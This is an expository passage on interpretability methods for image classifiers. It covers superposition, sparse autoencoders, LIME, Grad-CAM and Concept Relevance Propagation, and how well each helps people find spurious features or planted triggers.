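Polysemantic units, such as the one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, complicate ablation because removing one removes part of the evidence for several features. A leading explanation for these units is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this view, a feature is a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a pattern across units, and a layer can hold more features than it has units.

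Suppose a layer has two units whose activations can be negative, and it must represent snow, wheels and fur. It can give them three directions at 120° to each other:

$$\text{snow}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{wheels}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad \text{fur}=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The next layer computes a reading for each feature by multiplying the two activations by the feature's two numbers, adding the products and setting negative results to zero. A picture with only snow produces the activations (1, 0). The reading is 1 for snow and −0.5 for the other two features, which becomes zero, so all three readings are correct. A picture with both snow and wheels produces (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for those two features are only 0.5 each. With all three features present, the activations cancel and every reading is zero.

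Superposition works as long as the features involved seldom occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, a given pair appears together in one picture out of 10,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features suit superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

In this example, the first unit's activation changes with all three features. Ablating it erases snow and reduces the readings for wheels and fur to 0.75. A researcher who labelled the unit "snow" would see the expected loss of snow and might miss the effect on wheels and fur.

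It is uncertain how far this applies to real classifiers. Elhage and colleagues worked with very small networks and say it is unclear what generalises. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) adds that polysemantic units can persist even where performance doesn't strictly require them.

### Single filters against combinations

If features are directions, a weighted combination of units should identify a concept better than any one unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this on the five convolutional layers of AlexNet. For each of 682 concepts that people had outlined in photographs, they found the single filter whose active region best matched the outline. They then learned a weight $w_k$ for every filter in the layer and predicted the outline from

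$$M(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big),$$

where $T_k$ is filter $k$'s threshold from Network Dissection and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A second task, with 1,189 concepts, was to decide whether a concept appeared anywhere in the photograph.

| Share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best filter | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
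|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| Deciding whether it is present | 87.8% | 85.0% | 88.1% |

These results are on new photographs, so having more weights to adjust doesn't guarantee that the combination will do better. Most of its failures involved concepts with few training examples or very small objects.

Many concepts needed only some of the layer's filters. When Fong and Vedaldi combined only the filters with the largest weights, outlining worked best with about 8 of the last layer's 256 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Several concepts also relied on the same filter. Filter 66 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which seems more like a concept missing from the list than a jumble of meanings.

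The comparison shows where information about a concept is available, not whether the classifier uses it. A combination of units could outline grass very well even if the readout ignored grass. Fong and Vedaldi didn't ablate any units, so their results don't contradict the evidence that single units can matter a great deal to single classes.

### The case for keeping the unit

A unit has the advantage of being a fixed part of the network. Two researchers who study channel 136 of the same ResNet-50 are studying the same thing, whereas a learned direction depends on the data and method used to find it. A researcher can also ablate a unit exactly, without first approximating the layer.

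There is also reason to expect units to be more meaningful than arbitrary directions. A layer that sets negative values to zero acts on each unit separately, and Elhage and colleagues argue that this creates a "privileged basis", which encourages features to line up with units. The two rotation experiments support this for convolutional networks, since real channels were more meaningful than random mixtures of channels in both.

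*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) tries to keep these advantages while dealing with mixed meanings. Its method splits each channel that responds to several concepts into separate channels. According to *Spectral Superposition*, the method relies on different concepts reaching the mixed channel through different channels in the previous layer, and it rewires the network without retraining. Researchers can still visualise or ablate the resulting channels.

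### Sparse autoencoders for vision models

Most recent work replaces units with directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. This is a small network that a researcher trains on the activations $h$ of one layer while the original network stays fixed. It turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $s$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from the list:

$$s=\max(0,\,W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}s+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |s_i|.$$

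Each entry of $s$ is a feature whose direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours few active features over exact reconstruction.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares sparse autoencoder features with the original neurons of CLIP's vision transformer. It scores each feature or neuron by how similar the images that activate it are, as measured by a separate image model, with more weight on pairs of images that activate it strongly. Even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90% of the features scored better than the neurons. When people saw the top images for two features or neurons and judged which set was more uniform, their choice matched the score 79% of the time.

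This is good evidence that the features are easier to interpret than the neurons, but the size of the gap calls for some caution. The score first rescales each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 1. A neuron that takes both positive and negative values will then be partly "active" on almost every image, so its score will be close to the similarity of random pairs. A feature that is zero on most images avoids this whatever its meaning. These neurons are also positions in the transformer's running total, or in its final projection, where no step sets negative values to zero, so there is less reason to expect a clear meaning from them than from the channels of a convolutional network.

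The features also accounted for only 66.8% of the variation in the activations in the setting chosen for most experiments. Allowing only one active feature per image made the features purer but lowered that figure to 31.3%.

Changing the features can change a model's output. The same study attached an autoencoder to LLaVA, which uses CLIP to process pictures, then gave LLaVA a blank white image and raised one feature at a time. The similarity between LLaVA's one-word answer and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of pictures and class names score 0.185, and correct pairs score 0.283. The experiment compares altered with unaltered features, so it doesn't establish that changing an original neuron would work less well.

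Learned features still need descriptions, and relying on top images to describe them raises the same problems. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that these images may not explain a feature that isn't confined to one part of the picture. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) avoids using top images. Its method activates a feature while the model processes a blank image and has a language model describe what it "sees".

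*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) directly tested whether a classifier's predictions depend on features with clear meanings. Sharma trained a convolutional network to recognise 70 families of aircraft, which it did with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last 768 channels, and it preserved 99.8% of their variation. Sharma picked eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and took the 50 patches that activated each one most. The table compares the effect of blurring the area around the patch (up to 3 × 3 cells of the 7 × 7 grid) with the effect of setting the feature to zero everywhere in the image.

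| Change | Drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the area around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of the same image | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero | 0.000 | 0% |

The features respond to areas that matter to the prediction, but no single feature determines it. Blurring an area affects many features at once, so it is a much larger change than removing one feature. LIME would probably mark the same areas as important, but it would be a mistake to attribute an area's importance to the one feature whose label fits it.

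The features weren't pure either. One responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but also to areas near the engines. Eight hand-picked features are also a small sample. The dictionary may split one concept among several of its 8,192 entries, in which case ablating them together would do more damage. Sharma didn't ablate the network's original channels, so the experiment can't show whether the classifier depends more on the learned features than on the units they replace.

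## Which method finds a feature the classifier should not rely on?

People often want an explanation because they suspect that a classifier relies on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow, then checked whether LIME helped people notice. It did, but the snow was easy to see and suspect. Later experiments tested features that users had no reason to suspect, that were missing from the picture, or that had no specific location in it.

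### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

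The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's maps and answered again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student's answer mentioned snow or the background, and the majority decided.

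| | Before seeing LIME's maps | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named the snow only after seeing the maps. However, no control group answered the questions twice without maps, so some of these students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. Students could also have guessed snow from the classifier's two mistakes alone. In practice, test photographs often share the training data's bias, so there may be no such mistakes to learn from.

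The drop in trust is harder to interpret, because the students never saw a sound classifier. Maps that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same result. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with text, in which crowd workers compared two classifiers of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One classifier had learned from posts that still contained giveaways such as email headers and authors' names. It had the higher test accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) but did worse on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers who saw explanations from LIME or a simpler method were good at picking the classifier that would do better in the real world. But an author's name is easier to recognise as a giveaway than a highlighted superpixel, because the viewer has to work out which of the superpixel's properties matters.

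### Locating a trigger in the picture

Nobody knows for certain which features most real classifiers rely on, so explanations of them can't be checked against known answers. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created known answers by planting 12 flaws in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each flaw makes the network give a particular wrong class when a certain trigger appears, such as "cicada" for a photograph that contains a fork. Four triggers are small pasted pictures, four are everyday objects, and four are visual styles that cover the whole image.

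One part of the benchmark tested 16 attribution methods, including LIME, on 100 photographs that contained a pasted trigger, using two networks, a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. Each method's score was the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its map and a mask that was 1 inside the trigger and 0 everywhere else. For comparison, the benchmark also scored an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network.

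LIME, plain gradient maps and three other methods beat the edge detector on average, but by a modest margin. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Occlusion hides one patch of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes, which suits a compact trigger that determines the answer by itself. LIME hides about half the superpixels at once, and a superpixel boundary may cut through the trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features, so its advantage may not carry over to other flaws.

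The correlation is also a strict measure. If a trigger covers 8% of the picture and a map marks exactly half of the trigger and nothing else, the correlation is only 0.69, although anyone looking at the map would know where the problem was. Casper and colleagues took the methods from a software library and did not tune them. Even so, an edge detector is a weak baseline, and most of these methods had the great advantage of a picture that already contained the trigger.

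### Recognising a trigger from synthesised pictures

In the other part of the benchmark, Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that are given no pictures of the trigger and instead construct or search for pictures that lead the network to the wrong class. They recruited 1,000 people, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the results of all nine. For each of the 12 triggers, participants looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

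Four of the nine methods were versions of feature visualisation. Two visualised the output unit of the wrong class, and two visualised ten hidden units from the last layer. Casper and colleagues chose the ten by doubling each unit's activation on ordinary validation photographs and keeping the units that raised the wrong class's logit most on average.

Visualising the hidden units helped people less than visualising the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that this is because a network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern across several units, and because pictures of ten separate units show much that is unrelated to the trigger.

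The way the units were chosen may also have contributed to this result. Doubling the activation $h_k$ of a last-layer unit raises the logit of class $c$ by $w_{c,k}h_k$, so the method selects units with a large average contribution on ordinary photographs. A unit that responded only to a pasted smiley would be inactive on nearly all of these photographs, so it would probably not be among the ten selected. The result is therefore evidence against both selecting units this way and visualising them.

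Visualising the output unit was among the best methods when a small network generated the picture, but it was unsuccessful when the method optimised the picture's frequencies directly. The best single method brought people to an average of 49%. Showing them the results of all nine methods together gave the highest score, though not by a statistically significant margin.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest that produced a new record on the benchmark. Entrants were also asked to identify four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four.

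TextCAVs, one of the two successful entries, used the network's internal activations without relying on single units. It turns a word into a direction in the network's activation space, then measures how fast the class's logit rises along that direction. Its automatic version keeps the words to which the flawed network is much more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet network. The comparison is powerful, but someone auditing a hospital's classifier is unlikely to have a sound version to compare it with. The entrants also knew that a trigger existed and which class it produced.

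The 2023 benchmark by Casper and colleagues tested attribution and synthesis tools on different tasks, so it doesn't rank LIME against the visualisation of hidden units. It scored attribution maps by how well they overlapped a trigger in the picture, and synthesis tools by how often people recognised a trigger they had never seen. It didn't test whether people could name a trigger from LIME's maps, or how well a hidden unit's activation grid located one. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools, which is fair as a description of the data each needs, since LIME can't mark a trigger that isn't in the picture. They add that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, so ordinary spurious features may be harder to find with either approach.

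### When the user doesn't suspect the feature

People in these experiments either knew that something was wrong or saw mistakes that suggested it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help someone who does not know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs in which an artificial signal marked one class. One signal was a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

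They then checked that each network relied on its signal. They added the signal to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer changed to the marked class. A network counted as relying on the signal if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

The tests covered four kinds of gradient-based map but not LIME. To measure how well the maps revealed a known tag, Adebayo and colleagues scored each map's visual similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag. On their measure, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. They did the same for normal networks, which ignored the tag.

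| Map | Bone age: network relies on tag | Bone age: normal network | Dog breeds: network relies on tag | Dog breeds: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag when the network uses it, but often also when the network ignores it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map of a normal network was even slightly closer to the ideal. A user who saw a highlighted tag could therefore easily conclude that a sound classifier relies on it. LIME should in principle be less prone to this error, because hiding a tag that the network ignores barely changes the output.

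To simulate an unknown tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the two kinds of network on pictures without the tag. If the maps look alike, nothing would alert the user. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods, so their maps did differ. But a user normally has only one of the two networks and so can't compare their maps. Even a clear difference wouldn't identify the tag, because the tag isn't in the picture.

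Their study with 200 people is more direct evidence. The participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). Only some were warned about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user specifies, and a method that shows the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

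| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Spurious classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who used TCAV clearly rejected the spurious classifier, and only after a warning. The explanations had some effect even without a warning, as the median rating for the spurious classifier fell from 4 to 3. But people who saw influential training images also gave the normal classifier a 3, which suggests they had become more cautious in general rather than discovered the spurious feature. The wolf experiment couldn't rule out this kind of caution.

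*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score that can compare all types of explanation when the spurious feature is unknown, and argues less pessimistically that some of them may be effective. Both results could be right, because such a score measures whether an explanation contains evidence of the problem, while the study with 200 people measured whether users acted on that evidence.

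### When the feature isn't in the picture

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) give a clear example of a feature that a map of the test picture can't show. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows on photographs where the sheep appeared with a red square in the corner. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. When applied to one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. LIME would have had the same difficulty, because it can only hide parts of the picture, and the missing square isn't one of them.

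Their solution is to explain the training photographs that shaped the prediction. For a training image $a$ and a test image $b$, they compute how similarly the two would change the network's weights $\theta$ in a training step:

$$S(a,b)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(a),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(b)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an image with its correct label. A high score means that a small training step on $a$ would also reduce the loss on $b$. They then take the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of $a$, which shows the parts of the training photograph that matter most for this similarity. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential photographs showed sheep with a red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

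Running LIME on a training photograph of a sheep would be simpler, because the photograph contains a square to hide. With the default settings, LIME could still miss a uniformly red square, just as it missed the black tarantula.

### Asking people to label hidden units

Hidden units offer another way to find features that nobody suspects, because they provide a list of candidates to inspect. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used the last-layer units of a ResNet-50 whose training had made it robust to small, deliberate changes in the pixels. Units in such networks tend to be easier for people to interpret. For each class $c$, they ranked the 2,048 units by average contribution,

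$$\text{importance}_{c,k}=w_{c,k}\,\bar h_k,$$

where $\bar h_k$ is the unit's mean activation on training photographs that the network assigns to $c$. They kept the top five units for each of 232 ImageNet classes.

This is nearly the same rule that Casper and colleagues used to choose hidden units, but it averages over photographs of the class in question. If most photographs of a class contain a spurious feature, a unit that responds to that feature will be active on average and can be selected. A planted trigger that is missing from the photographs can't raise a unit's average in this way.

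Five crowd workers judged each pair of class and unit. They saw the five photographs of the class that activated the unit most, with heatmaps of where it was active and versions altered to activate it more. They also saw a description of the class and three example photographs. They then said whether the unit's focus was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi called the unit "core" for that class if most workers chose the main object, and "spurious" otherwise. For example, fingers are spurious for "band aid".

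Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, across 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, across 357 classes. The labelling takes considerable but manageable work. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that 137 workers labelled the additional 768 classes, at about 140 tasks each.

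Each label was based on only five photographs, so Singla and Feizi checked whether it held more widely. For each spurious unit, they took the 65 training photographs of the class that activated it most, then showed new workers the top five and the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers said that the focus was the same in both sets. In the extension to all classes, the same was true of 87% of spurious pairs and 96% of core pairs.

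The label shows that a feature is not part of the object, but not that a given classifier relies on it. To test this, Singla and Feizi used each unit's heatmap $m$ as a mask and added random noise $z$ to the photograph where the unit was active:

$$x' = x+\sigma\,(z\odot m).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. They chose a noise level that left the content recognisable, then measured how much accuracy fell. They avoided black patches, which can themselves mislead a network.

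An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across four ordinary networks, noise in spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much on average as noise in core regions.

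The overall count is less conclusive than the striking case of the drake. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, adding noise to some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than adding noise to some core region. This compares the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core one, so a class with several regions could meet the 20-point threshold even if the network relied mainly on the object.

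As in Sharma's aircraft experiment, a region's importance can differ from the importance of the feature that gave it its label. The difference may be larger in Salient ImageNet, because the units belong to the robust network while the noise test is applied to other networks, which may respond to something else in the same water.

However, nobody had to suspect water in advance, which is the main advantage over a test with a known tag. Someone still has to look at enough units, and a sixth or seventh would probably have revealed more, since spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up. Spurious features can also be harder to recognize than water is for a duck. Few people, for example, could say whether a faint line on an X-ray is part of a disease.

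### Leaving the search to software

Sorting LIME maps or other attribution maps automatically can reduce the work of inspecting them one by one. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups the attribution maps of many pictures so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. If a network recognises some horses by a copyright tag in the corner, the maps that highlight the corner should form their own group.

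Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy where data were scarce and the spurious feature almost always accompanied its class. It performed poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. This is a serious limitation because the most useful pictures, those that show the spurious feature without the class or the class without the feature, are too rare to form a clear group.

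Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, instead had a language model inspect features from inside a network. They worked with chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In their 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did.

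A sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features was trained on the network's activations, and the 120 features that best separated the two classes were kept. A language model then rated how spurious each one was from 0 to 10, without any labels for drains. It gave 38 features a score of at least 8. Several of these responded to drains, and others to heart monitor wires, printed text and the edges of the image.

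To test whether these features mattered, Fel and colleagues trained the final classifier with a penalty for relying on them. They divided patients into four groups by whether they had the disease and whether they had a drain, and measured accuracy on the worst group. Ordinary training gave 33.3%, and training on data in which drains were equally common in both classes gave 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that figure.

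This is good evidence that the language model found features the classifier had used. But it doesn't fully test whether the language model can find an unknown feature, because the instructions told it to look for medical equipment and anything else unrelated to the disease. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. An accuracy of 56.0% is also not much better than guessing between two classes.

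### Features that cover the whole image

A map can mark spurious features that have a location, such as a tag, a drain or a patch of water, but some spurious features have none. *SpurBreast* (2025) provides breast scans in which the strength of the MRI scanner's magnetic field predicts the label. Field strength affects the whole scan, so even a perfect map could only highlight all of it.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues, including Ribeiro, who introduced LIME, tested LIME directly on less visible features in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They trained 100 networks, each on pictures of two similar bird species, but assigned the labels at random and altered the pictures with one of the two labels. The alteration was a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue, usually in only part of the picture. A network could therefore score well only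 by using the alteration, and 70 of them were right more than 95% of the time.

For these networks, nearly all of a map's total score should fall inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested, which also included plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and SHAP, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. A map with random scores would place about 40% there.

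Some of these failures are predictable for LIME because, by default, it replaces a region with a colour that preserves the region's average brightness. Zhou and colleagues also found that maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

The same difficulty appears in the other experiments. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, the gradient-based maps and TCAV all did poorly at revealing one of the signals, a blurred background, even when the user knew about it. Only the ranking of training images reflected the blur, with more blurred images near the top. In the benchmark of Casper and colleagues, no method helped people recognise the four style triggers, although these changed the network's answer in 82% to 100% of cases. The contest a year later didn't solve the problem either. The styles may be too hard for current methods to reproduce or for people to recognise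 in the results.

Hidden units should have an advantage here, because a unit can respond to blur or brightness anywhere in an image, and a person might notice what the photographs that activate it most strongly have in common. Existing tests don't establish this. Singla and Feizi warn that their procedure may miss signals that aren't tied to a particular part of the image, because it relies on heatmaps and altered pictures to show workers what a unit responds to.

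Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before anyone relies on its explanations. The developer first trains a network that is certain to use a known feature of the kind in question, then checks whether the method highlights it. For a scanner's field strength, the developer would train the network on scans whose labels depend only on the scanner. If LIME's maps or the descriptions of hidden units didn't reveal the scanner's influence on that network, finding no sign of it in the real classifier with the same method would not show that the classifier ignores the scanner.

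## Can one explanation show both the region and the feature?

An explanation can show both the features missing from a LIME map and the regions missing from a list of units if it gives each important unit its own map of the photograph. Several white-box methods do this, and LIME can too if a researcher runs it on hidden units instead of a class score.

### Grad-CAM adds up the maps it could have shown

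Grad-CAM builds its map from the channels of one convolutional layer, usually the last. Each channel's weight is the average gradient of the class's logit over the channel's cells. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_{c,k}=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)},\qquad G_c(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\,A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

ResNet-50 averages each final channel over its 49 cells and multiplies the average by the readout weight, so the gradient is $w_{c,k}/49$ at every cell. Channel $k$ therefore adds $w_{c,k}A_k(i,j)/49$ to cell $(i,j)$. Over all the cells, these amounts sum to $w_{c,k}h_k$, the unit's exact contribution to the logit.

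Grad-CAM adds up 2,048 small maps, each with a known contribution, to produce one map of 49 numbers. Suppose a unit for red adds 0.3 at the cell over a flicker's head and a unit for black eyes adds 0.1. Grad-CAM shows 0.4 there, and would show the same if the two amounts were swapped. Units whose contributions cancel disappear from the map, as they do from LIME's map of a logit.

Showing this layer's strongest channels separately gives only coarse maps, because each cell stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels and its activation can depend on pixels well outside that square. A finer map requires tracing each channel back to the pixels.

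### Passing relevance back through one channel

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), from Achtibat and colleagues, does this by extending an older method called Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the logit of one class and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and its input $i$ contributes $a_i w_{ij}$ to its sum, then $i$ receives

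$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

Each input's score is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the logit.

CRP adds one step. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero and then continues downwards. This produces a map of that channel's part in this prediction, and the map's values sum to the channel's share of the logit.

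A tiny example network has two pixels, one on the flicker's head with the value 2 and one on its breast with the value 1. A "red" unit gives both pixels a weight of 1, so its activation is 3. A "dots" unit gives them weights of 0.5 and 3, so its activation is 4. The readout weights are 2 and 1, which makes the logit 6 + 4 = 10.

| Map | Head | Breast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP, "red" unit only | 4 | 2 | 6 |
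| CRP, "dots" unit only | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| LRP, all units | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The LRP map gives equal relevance to the head and the breast. The two CRP maps show that the head matters mainly for its colour and the breast mainly for its dots.

Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to the photograph of a northern flicker whose ordinary attribution map marked the eye and the red stripe. They named the most relevant channels by looking at example images. Channels for black eyes and a red spot belonged to the head, and two channels for dots belonged to the torso. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature, although the ordinary map had highlighted the head.

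A less important feature can look brighter on a relevance map because the colours show relevance per pixel. A total relevance of 3 spread over 300 pixels gives each pixel 0.01, while a total of 1 spread over 20 pixels gives each 0.05, so the less important feature looks five times as bright. LIME scores whole superpixels, which makes this less likely, but it can still underrate a feature spread across many superpixels.

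CRP can also produce something close to a LIME map, with regions labelled by concept. The "concept atlas" divides the photograph into superpixels, adds up each channel's relevance within each one, and colours it by the channel with the highest total. For the flicker, the atlas showed that the "red spot" channel was the second most relevant in the tail, where a stripe of red is easy to overlook.

The same procedure can restrict relevance at several layers at once to find which simpler channels a complex one depends on. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel that Achtibat and colleagues named "animal on branch" depended on lower-layer channels that respond to horizontal wood and to colourful feathers.

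### Choosing example images by relevance

To interpret a channel's map, a reader also needs to know what the channel responds to. Researchers usually illustrate this with the photographs that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the photographs in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction, a method they call Relevance Maximization.

Choosing images by activation and by relevance can give different results because a strong activation may have no effect on later layers. Suppose unit $a$ affects the output only through a later unit that computes $\max(0,\,a-b)$. In one photograph, $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 6, so the later unit outputs 0 and $a$ has no relevance. In another, $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1, so $a$ affects the output. The first photograph ranks higher by activation and the second by relevance. For one strongly active neuron in a ResNet, the correlation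 between activation and relevance across images was 0.547.

One channel of a VGG16 shows how much the choice between activation and relevance can matter. Of the ten classes that activated it most on average, eight were road vehicles, and the others were bananas and artichokes. The classes for which it was most relevant were alligators, limousines and crocodiles. The channel was the second most relevant in its layer for the alligator photograph where it had the most relevance, but ranked only 27th, with 0.8% of the layer's relevance, for the ambulance photograph that activated it most.

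The alligator figure also shows a limit of short explanations. The second most relevant channel accounted for only 5.1% of the layer's total absolute relevance, so an explanation that named five channels this relevant would cover about a quarter of the total.

The photographs that most activated a second channel contained thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs, but those chosen by relevance mostly contained writing. The writing turned out to be a faint watermark on photographs of several ImageNet classes, including safes, whistles, mops and can openers, and the network used it as evidence for those classes. To test how much one "safe" prediction depended on the watermark, Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant channels in the watermarked area to zero, one after another. The network still recognised the safe without these channels, although they had contributed to the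 prediction.

The images chosen by activation correctly show that the channel responds to thin white lines, and the network uses it properly for pumas' whiskers. These images show what can trigger the channel, while the images chosen by relevance show what the network mostly uses it for. It makes sense to look at both, because the first kind is needed to predict false alarms and the second is better for finding spurious features.

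Relevance also distinguishes channels that look redundant. In another VGG16, four channels responded to buttons, and all four were active on a photograph of a remote control. Two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", one for keyboard keys counted against it, and the fourth had almost no effect. For a photograph of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. A LIME map of the logit would give the buttons a single score that combined evidence for and against the class.

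### Do the extra pictures help people?

Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP on people with no particular background in AI. They fine-tuned two VGG16 networks, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. All the test pictures had the border. Participants saw explanations of the networks' predictions and had to decide whether the border had affected each one. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw one kind of explanation.

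| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with images chosen by relevance | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. LRP and SHAP, a method related to LIME and based on Shapley values, fell between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

The biggest practical gain may be in the last column. When the network had ignored the border, people still wrongly blamed it in 27% of cases with CRP, compared with almost half with Grad-CAM. The group using integrated gradients did worst despite being the most confident (about 77%), so confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy. Participants rated CRP's explanations the least clear, probably because there was more to look at.

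The study doesn't separate the effect of the channel maps from that of the example images, so either could explain most of the gain. Participants also knew that the border was the suspected artefact, so the study doesn't show whether CRP helps people discover an unknown one.

### What depends on the propagation rule

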